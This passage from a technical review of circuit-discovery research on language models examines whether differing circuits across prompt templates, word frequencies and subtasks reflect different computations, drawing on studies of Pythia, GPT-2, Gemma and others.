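- "The senators like to watch television shows and", where the next verb has to agree with "senators"
- "The teachers the parent", where the next verb has to agree with "parent"

The output measure was the probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. On the prompt about the parent, it was 0.12 for the full model and 0.07 for that prompt's own circuit. With the circuit from the prompt about senators, it was −0.22, so the model favoured the wrong form. The parent circuit did much better on the prompt about senators, giving 0.26 where the full model gave 0.35. The two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.13. This one pair of prompts shows that a circuit can have the opposite effect on a new phrasing, but not how often such failures occur.

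Wu and colleagues regard template-dependent circuits as redundant algorithms, because a person could solve all these prompts with a single rule. But a transformer may have to process the prompts differently. In the example about the parent, the noun that determines the verb is the last word, so its information is already at the position of the prediction. In the example about the senators, attention heads have to move the noun's information there from the start of the sentence. The circuits may therefore differ partly because the noun is in a different place, even if the model applies the same rule once the information arrives.

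Forcing a model to use fewer connections might make it reuse one circuit for several templates. Wu and colleagues tested this on transformers that Leo Gao and colleagues had trained in 2025 to write Python code with most of their weights fixed at zero. In one task, the model had to close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the other, it had to continue correctly after "else" or "elif". Each circuit contained about 5.2% of the model's edges. The table gives the average Jaccard index for circuits from different templates:

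| Model | Quotation marks | "else" or "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.369 | 0.393 |
| 14.8 million non-zero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| 3.7 million non-zero weights | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| 0.9 million non-zero weights | 0.342 | 0.450 |

The model with 3.7 million non-zero weights is the fairest match for the ordinary one because their test losses are similar. Its circuits for different templates overlapped less than the ordinary model's on the quotation mark task and about as much on the other task. In models with even fewer non-zero weights, circuits overlapped more across templates, but also more across the two tasks. A model with very few connections may have to use the same ones for everything, which would make its circuits more consistent across templates but less specific to each task.

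However, these circuits overlap much more than random ones would. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.312 share nearly half of their edges, while two random sets, each with 5.2% of the edges, would have an index of about 0.03. The experiment doesn't show how much of this overlap is specific to the task and how much the model uses for any Python code.

### The same head with a different signal

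Even when two phrasings use the same heads, those heads may receive different information. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, 2026) studies this with ACC++, a method that finds a circuit from a single run on one prompt, without patching. ACC++ identifies the components that cause an attention head to attend where it does, and the signals they send it. A signal is the small part of an activation that affects where the head attends, and many signals can be described in a few words.

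On indirect object sentences, the circuits formed well-defined clusters by prompt structure. The heads received systematically different signals in each cluster, corresponding to different ways of identifying the right name. Franco also compared indirect object prompts in four languages. The models reused components across languages, but the signals were often specific to one language. The distances between the circuits were consistent with how closely related the languages are.

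A list of important heads can't show whether the information passed between them differs across templates. A name mover head could have the same score on two templates even if one set of heads directs its attention away from the repeated name in the first, and another set directs its attention to a name in a certain position in the second.

### Why averaged circuits can look stable under paraphrase

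In Méloux and colleagues' experiments on paraphrased datasets, the circuits overlapped fairly well, with a mean Jaccard index of about 0.80. Wu and colleagues nevertheless cite that work as evidence that paraphrasing can produce dramatically different circuits. The two groups made different comparisons. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits based on edge scores averaged over each dataset, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits from individual prompts.

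Averaging scores over prompts can completely hide template dependence. Suppose edge s scores 1 on every prompt, edge a scores 1 only on template A, and edge b scores 1 only on template B. The circuits for the two templates are {s, a} and {s, b}, which have a Jaccard index of 1/3. But in any dataset that contains both templates equally, the average scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If all other edges score close to 0, every such dataset gives the circuit {s, a, b}, so the index between any two of these datasets is 1, even though no single prompt uses the whole circuit.

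The tasks and circuit sizes also differed. The clearest split between templates was on subject–verb agreement, for which Méloux and colleagues had no paraphrases. They started from the 30 highest-scoring edges, while the circuits for single prompts usually contained hundreds or thousands of edges. A few strong edges could recur across phrasings even if most of the weaker ones changed. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to run both comparisons on the same prompts at the same circuit sizes.

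### Scoring each token position separately

Rephrasing a prompt also moves the important words to other positions, but most scoring methods add up an edge's effects over all positions. Opposite effects can then cancel, and an edge with a large effect at only one position can rank too low. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* measured both problems on indirect object prompts in GPT-2 small by ranking the edges with different rules and comparing the top 1%.

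Letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top edges. Adding the absolute scores across positions instead of taking the largest changed 17.5%. Using the same rule on different samples of prompts changed only about 4%.

Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching, gives each component a separate node at every token position. Most edges connect two components at the same position, and EAP can score these as usual. Information moves between positions only inside attention heads, through the queries, keys and values. To score one of these connections, the method recalculates the head's output with a single query, key or value corrupted:

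estimated score = (head's output with that one vector corrupted − its clean output) · gradient at the head's output

The clean output comes second in this subtraction, so a negative score means that the connection supports the behaviour.

Like AtP\*, the method recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after the head.

These scores can be averaged over prompts only if each position means the same thing in every prompt. In "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", the word "war" is one token, but "Black Plague" in the same place would take up more and shift the words after it. The method therefore divides each prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject or the start year, using a list of labels called a schema. It adds up the scores within each span and averages the totals over the prompts. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, can write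 the schema and apply it to each prompt.

The schema affects how faithful the circuits are. On the greater-than task, Claude's first schema put all four digits of the start year in one span, and small circuits were less faithful than those found with a human-written schema. When the researchers also told Claude which tokens most influenced the model's output, it separated the last two digits from the century, as the human schema did, and the difference in faithfulness disappeared.

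In GPT-2 small, position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness with far fewer edges than circuits that ignore position on the greater-than and indirect-object tasks. The same was true in Llama-3-8B on the indirect-object task and a test of gender bias. Part of the difference comes from how edges are counted, since a circuit that ignores position has to include each chosen edge at every position, even where it doesn't matter.

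The method makes scores more precise within a template but doesn't combine templates, because every prompt has to contain the same spans in the same order. If two indirect object sentences put the recipient and the giver in opposite orders, they would need either separate circuits or labels such as "first name" and "second name", which don't identify which name is the answer.

### Redefining the task or reporting each template

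Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This definition would depend on how the model processes prompts instead of on a person's judgement, and it could help predict which prompts an intervention will affect. They acknowledge that researchers don't yet have a principled way to decide when two templates use the same circuit.

The definition also makes consistency circular, because any prompt that uses a different circuit would be excluded from the task. The boundaries of a task would also depend on the researcher's choice of nodes and attribution method. In the Gemma models, Li and Subramani used EAP-IG and found identical circuits of heads and MLP blocks for Boolean logic and identifying indirect objects, so these would be one task. With neurons as nodes, circuits for individual examples overlap so little that almost every prompt could be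 its own task. Switching from EAP-IG to RelP would change the boundaries too.

Franco's alternative, as Wu and colleagues describe it, is to report one circuit per template. This avoids combining edges that never work together, and circuits within a template are usually similar, so each template's circuit has a clear meaning. Wu and colleagues object that the number of templates is unlimited and that circuits for known templates guarantee nothing about a new one. If the circuits form a few clusters, as they did for indirect objects, a researcher may need far fewer circuits than templates, but a new phrasing can still fall outside every cluster.

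Reporting results by template is better because it keeps the human definition of the task, which a circuit can fail to meet. To support a claim about the whole task, the researcher then needs to test the circuit on templates that were not used to find it. To show that the circuit is also specific to the task, the researcher has to ablate it on unrelated tasks and compare the damage with that from ablating those tasks' own circuits, matched for size and number of MLP blocks.

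## Whether different circuits perform different computations

When a model's circuits for two kinds of input differ, researchers often conclude that the model processes the inputs differently. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Two sets of inputs yield different circuits.
2. Different circuits perform different computations.
3. Therefore, the model processes the two sets of inputs differently.

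Resampling alone can change the circuit that a search finds, so showing that circuits differ between kinds of input requires a comparison with repeated searches on the same kind of input. Even a reliable difference in edges doesn't show that the circuits perform different computations.

### Structure, function and computation

Two circuits are structurally equivalent if they contain the same edges, and functionally equivalent if they give the same outputs on the same prompts. The Jaccard index measures only structural similarity. In the toy model min(1, a + b), the circuits {a} and {b} have an index of 0, but both output 1 on the clean prompt.

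Circuits can also differ without any backup mechanism. Suppose ten edges each add 1 to the logit difference, and the model needs a total of at least 7 to give the right answer. Any seven edges are enough, so there are 120 smallest circuits, and two of them can share as few as four edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.4. All 120 perform the same computation, adding up signals. If a researcher drew five of these circuits at random, an average of 1.7 edges would appear in all five, which is too few to give the right answer. An average of 8.4 would appear in at least three, which is usually enough.

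Two circuits can be functionally equivalent, meaning they give the same output for every input, and still perform different computations. For example, one program can find the largest number in a list by sorting the list, and another by scanning it once. To tell them apart, a researcher has to examine the intermediate results.

### Copying common and rare words

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the second premise with a task in which the rule stays the same and only the frequency of the words changes. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again, after which the model has to predict the target. In a shortened version, the correct next word after "river stone lamp cloud table river stone" is "lamp".

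The study sorted words into four bands by how often each occurs in the Pythia models' training data, and matched the bands for word length. A control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. In the corrupted prompts, random words from the same band replaced the five repeated words. The study ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions, with new words each time, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This produced 75 circuits, each a set of edges.

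The table compares the circuits' overlap with their accuracy on new prompts:

| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
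| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, a statistically reliable difference in every model. Circuits for rare words were also larger in the four larger models. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for the rarest band contained 3.2% of the model's edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common band. But the circuits worked almost as well on other bands as on their own, so looking only at structure could mislead a researcher into concluding that the model has extra mechanisms for rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between structure and function phantom specialisation.

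### The transfer test and the shared core

To find out what the differing edges do, the researchers started from a universal core, the edges that occur in the circuits for all five conditions. They added the edges specific to one condition and measured how much accuracy rose:

transfer efficiency = average rise on the other conditions / rise on the edges' own condition

A transfer efficiency of 1 means that the added edges raise accuracy equally in every condition, and a value near 0 means that they raise it only in their own. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the edges' own condition and 73.3 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 0.97. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 point. The lowest transfer efficiency was 0.81, in Pythia-70M, which often fails the task even when intact.

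These figures may not isolate the effect of condition-specific edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues define condition-specific edges as those found in only one condition, but the reported rises equal the entire gap between the universal core and the complete circuits. The added sets may therefore have included edges shared by two to four conditions, which would be more likely to transfer. If so, the test adds little to the accuracy comparison in the table.

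The result for the shared core is clearer. In the four larger models, edges that occur in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the universal core and the complete circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, the universal core alone reached only 14% of the complete circuits' accuracy. As in the ten-edge example, few edges appear in every circuit, but the edges that appear in most circuits are enough.

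Most edges found in only one condition disappeared in repeat searches. About 1% of them appeared in all three searches, compared with 57–82% of edges in the universal core. Previous token heads were overrepresented in the universal core, as were induction heads in the larger models. Together, these two types of head form the known mechanism for copying repeated text.

The circuits are not fully interchangeable, however. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands had an accuracy of 92.1% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands had only 71.7% on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the larger circuits for rare words contain most of the edges in the smaller circuits for common words. That is plausible, but it also means that some circuits for common words leave out edges that help with rare ones, which an average over all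 pairs of conditions does not show.

### Swapping activations between bands

In another test, which didn't use the circuits, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position of one prompt with the stream from a prompt in another band, and counted how often the model then gave the other prompt's target word. In the four larger models, it did so at least 94% of the time. This rate differed by at most 0.4 percentage points from the rate for two prompts in the same band.

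This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems. Swapping worked best at the last layer in the three smallest models and at a late layer in the other two. At those layers, the stream at the last position already largely determines the answer. The result therefore shows that the bands represent a nearly finished answer in a compatible form, but the model could have reached that answer in different ways.

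One measurement, the logit lens, did find a difference in how the model processes common and rare words. It applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream after each layer to estimate what the model would predict at that point. The prediction settled 61–72% of the way through the layers for common words and 78–90% for rare words. The cause is unknown. The original argument's conclusion could therefore be partly true even if the differences between circuits don't support it.

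### What the tests could have missed

A circuit's advantage on its own condition had to be at least 1.3–2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, for the transfer test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The measured advantages were 1.6–2.9 points and statistically significant in all five models.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this remaining advantage to the use of corrupted activations as replacements, because the advantage was at most 1.2 points under zero ablation. But zero ablation left the three largest models with almost no accuracy, so those models could hardly have shown an advantage. Under mean ablation, the advantage was not statistically significant in any model, but the estimates for the three largest models rose to between 5 and 7 points. These results are evidence against separate mechanisms for each band, but they do not rule out modest specialisation.

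ACDC's edges don't distinguish token positions, so the study couldn't detect whether two bands used the same edge at different positions. The bands could also use different features inside the same component. The study didn't test for either kind of specialisation, and it covered only one family of models.

### Keeping whole nodes or only the chosen edges

The size of a circuit's apparent effect also depends on what the researcher leaves intact when testing it. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges carry clean activations. Source-level evaluation, a form of node-level evaluation, leaves intact every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge.

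Suppose a head has three outgoing edges that add 1, 2 and 3 to the logit difference, and the circuit contains only the edge that adds 1. Edge-level evaluation recovers 1 of the 6 points, or 17%. Source-level evaluation recovers all 6, including the 5 from the two edges outside the circuit.

When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the universal core both ways, source-level evaluation raised its accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and 85 in Pythia-1.4B. The core is deliberately incomplete, so the inflation would be smaller for a complete circuit that already performs well. Still, source-level evaluation can make an inadequate set of edges look sufficient, and it can hide differences between circuits. If one circuit contains a head's edge to the logits and another contains the same head's edge to a later MLP block, source-level evaluation keeps both edges in both circuits.

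Source-level evaluation is still appropriate for a claim about which components matter. A claim that two circuits use different connections needs edge-level evaluation.

### A second task and a positive control

The researchers repeated part of the study with a subject–verb agreement task, in which a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb. They compared three frequency bands matched for word length. Circuits were 0.2–1.9 percentage points more accurate on their own band, and only the result for Pythia-410M (1.9 points) remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The edges shared by at least three of the five conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

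This replication is a weaker test of the second premise because the first premise hardly held. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated searches on the same band. The replication also left out the swapping experiment.

A failure to find separate mechanisms means little if the method couldn't have found them. The researchers therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two different rules. The first token of the prompt told the model which rule to use:

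- Copying: find the earlier occurrence of a given token and answer with the token that followed it.
- Lookup: ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table that pairs each token with another.

Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not lookup, while ablating the MLP blocks after the first layer damaged lookup but not copying. This confirmed, before any search for circuits, that the rules relied on different components.

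The same method then found a clear difference between circuits for different rules in all six models. The mean Jaccard index was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Circuits transferred almost perfectly to new data for the same rule, but their accuracy on the other rule was 57.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between the two rules' answers. The mean transfer efficiency between rules was −0.06, so edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

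The control shows that the method can detect a complete separation between attention heads and MLP blocks in a small model, but not that it would detect two partly overlapping mechanisms in a large pretrained one.

### Non-identifiability

An explanation is non-identifiable if other explanations meet the same criteria equally well, so that even perfect measurements could not single it out. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. They trained these MLP-only networks on simple Boolean functions, which take true or false inputs and give a true or false output.

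They followed two strategies. One was to find a circuit and then interpret what it does, and the other was to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Both led to multiple answers:

- Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour.
- A single circuit had several valid interpretations.
- Several algorithms matched the network's response to interventions.
- A single algorithm matched different parts of the network's activation space.

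One circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose a unit's output is high when both inputs are high and low otherwise. If high means "true", the unit computes AND. If low means "true", the output is true whenever at least one input is true, so the unit computes OR. The circuit alone doesn't determine which description is right, though the way other parts of the model use the signals might.

This is strong evidence for the small networks because Méloux and colleagues checked every candidate circuit, rather than using a search method that might have missed the best one. A language model has too many candidates to check them all. GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, for example, have about 10⁹⁷⁸¹ subsets.

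Instability between searches doesn't prove non-identifiability, since sampling noise or inaccurate scores can change the result even if there is exactly one best circuit. A search can also return the same circuit every time when another would work just as well. For example, in min(1, a + b), a program that always tests a first will remove it and return {b} on every run, although {a} is equally good.

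To show non-identifiability, a researcher has to verify that the different circuits all meet the criteria. Bayat Makou and colleagues come closer to this than comparing edges alone would. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of edges occurred in all three circuits from repeated searches on the same band, but each circuit performed about as well on the other searches' data as on its own. The universal core's poor performance is further evidence of non-identifiability, because if one small set of edges were both necessary and sufficient, every successful circuit would contain it, and so would the core.

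However, the circuits were only approximately faithful, and accuracy is a lenient test because a circuit can give the right top answer even when its probabilities are quite different from the full model's. The researchers conclude that their evidence supports both that the search for circuits is unstable and that multiple circuits are valid. The evidence doesn't establish that the model itself has several independent routes to the answer, although self-repair might suggest that it does. To test that, they would have to ablate several circuits, separately and together.

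### Circuit stability as a sign of generalisation

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Alan Sun gives more weight to differences between circuits. He argues that a model that has learned a general rule should apply it consistently across the parts of a task, so circuits that change from one part to another may show where the model will fail.

Sun avoids the problem of choosing a cut-off by using soft circuits, which keep the importance score of every edge. He divides a task into subtasks, such as additions with different numbers of digits, and calculates the rank correlation between the soft circuits of two subtasks. Two soft circuits are α-equivalent if their correlation is at least α. A model's stability on the task is:

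stability = lowest value, over the chosen ways of dividing the task, of the average correlation between two randomly drawn subtasks

A model is ε-circuit stable if this value is above ε. More common subtasks count more in the average.

Sun applied these definitions to three cases:

| Task and models | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, Gemma-2-2B | 64 combinations of one to eight digits in each number | Five groups of similar circuits; swapping the lengths of the two numbers could change both the circuit and the accuracy |
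| Boolean expressions, phi-1.5 | Expressions with and without parentheses | Different circuits in both the cases where parentheses matter and the case where they don't |
| Judging statements about sports, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B | Prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning increased both accuracy and circuit stability |

The order of the numbers should not matter in addition, but the circuits in the addition experiment differed depending on whether the longer number came first or second, and accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points. This fits Sun's view that the model hasn't learned a general rule for addition. The five groups of subtasks depend partly on his choice of α = 0.6. At α = 0.4 all the subtasks formed one group, and as α approached 1 almost every subtask formed its own.

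The Boolean experiment shows why stability is not always desirable. Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value doesn't change the answer, but Phi-1.5 used different circuits for expressions with and without them, and its performance fell by 40%. When the expressions also contained "and", parentheses could change the answer, so the model should have used different circuits. It did, and its performance stayed about the same. Researchers therefore need to know whether the subtasks require different processing before they can interpret an unstable circuit.

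The sports experiment is preliminary. Sun divided the statements into five random groups rather than meaningful subtasks, so the result measures how much the scores vary between samples. The increase in stability also doesn't show that more stable circuits caused the higher accuracy.

Scores close to zero can make a rank correlation misleadingly low, as with the noising and denoising rankings of attention heads. Suppose three edges score 3, 0.02 and 0.01 on one subtask and 3, 0.01 and 0.02 on another. The same edge dominates both, but the correlation is only 0.5 because the two negligible edges swap ranks. Gemma-2-2B has more than 79,000 edges in Sun's graph, so there could be many such swaps.

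Sun acknowledges that different soft circuits can implement the same procedure. He considers this an advantage of his measure because a model with duplicate mechanisms is more complicated, and learning theory gives weaker guarantees of generalisation for more complicated models. But soft circuits can differ even when the model has no duplicate mechanisms.

The two studies are compatible because they vary different features of the input. Word frequency doesn't change the rule for copying, whereas the number of digits can change which digits the model has to align and carry. Measuring circuit stability can therefore provide a useful warning, even though different circuits don't always mean different computations. Sun's cases show that circuits and performance can change together, but they don't include a test of whether one subtask's circuit works on another. Such a test would help show whether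 the addition groups use different mechanisms.

### Different edges, similar steering vectors

A small check in *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) shows how different circuits can have nearly the same practical use. *CircuitSteer* makes a behaviour less likely by adding steering vectors to a model's residual stream. Its circuits link learned features in different layers if the features are active on the same prompts, have similar directions, and occur together more often on prompts associated with the behaviour. At each layer, the steering vector is the average direction of the circuit's features.

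The researchers built circuits from two random samples of prompts in Gemma-2-2B. The cosine similarity in the table is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction:

| Behaviour | Jaccard index of edges | Cosine similarity of steering vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | 0.765 | 0.898 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 0.579 | 0.969 |

The reduction in each behaviour was also similar for both samples. Saadatinia and colleagues point out that averaging makes the vectors insensitive to which edges the circuit includes. The comparison covers only two samples, and the edges come from correlations between features rather than interventions on them. The comparison therefore shows that the differences hardly matter for steering, but it doesn't show that the circuits perform the same computation.

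When the researchers replaced the contrasting prompts for the second behaviour with unrelated text, the new circuit shared no edges with the original. The vectors' similarity fell to about 0.33, and steering no longer had any effect.

### Tests for a real difference in mechanism

To show that a model uses different mechanisms for two sets of inputs, a researcher can begin by searching for a circuit several times on each set. Circuits from different sets should differ more than circuits from the same set. The researcher then tests each circuit on both sets at the edge level, using circuits of similar size because larger ones tend to transfer better. Each circuit should do clearly better on its own set, and this advantage should remain under other types of ablation that leave the model accurate enough for the advantage to be measured.

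Removing the edges specific to each set from the full model gives more direct evidence. These invented results would strongly suggest separate mechanisms:

| Edges removed | Fall in accuracy on set A | Fall in accuracy on set B |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to A | 40 points | 1 point |
| Specific to B | 2 points | 35 points |

If removing either group of edges hurt performance on both sets equally, the model would be using both groups for both sets. If neither removal hurt performance, the researcher would have to remove both groups together, because each might be able to replace the other.

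Even circuits that transfer perfectly might reach the same answers by different algorithms. A researcher can test for this by swapping an intermediate result between the two sets of prompts, at a layer where the model has not yet worked out the answer. In the indirect object task, this could be the signal about which name occurs twice. If the signal works when swapped between prompts from the same set but not from different sets, the model represents or uses that information differently in the two sets.
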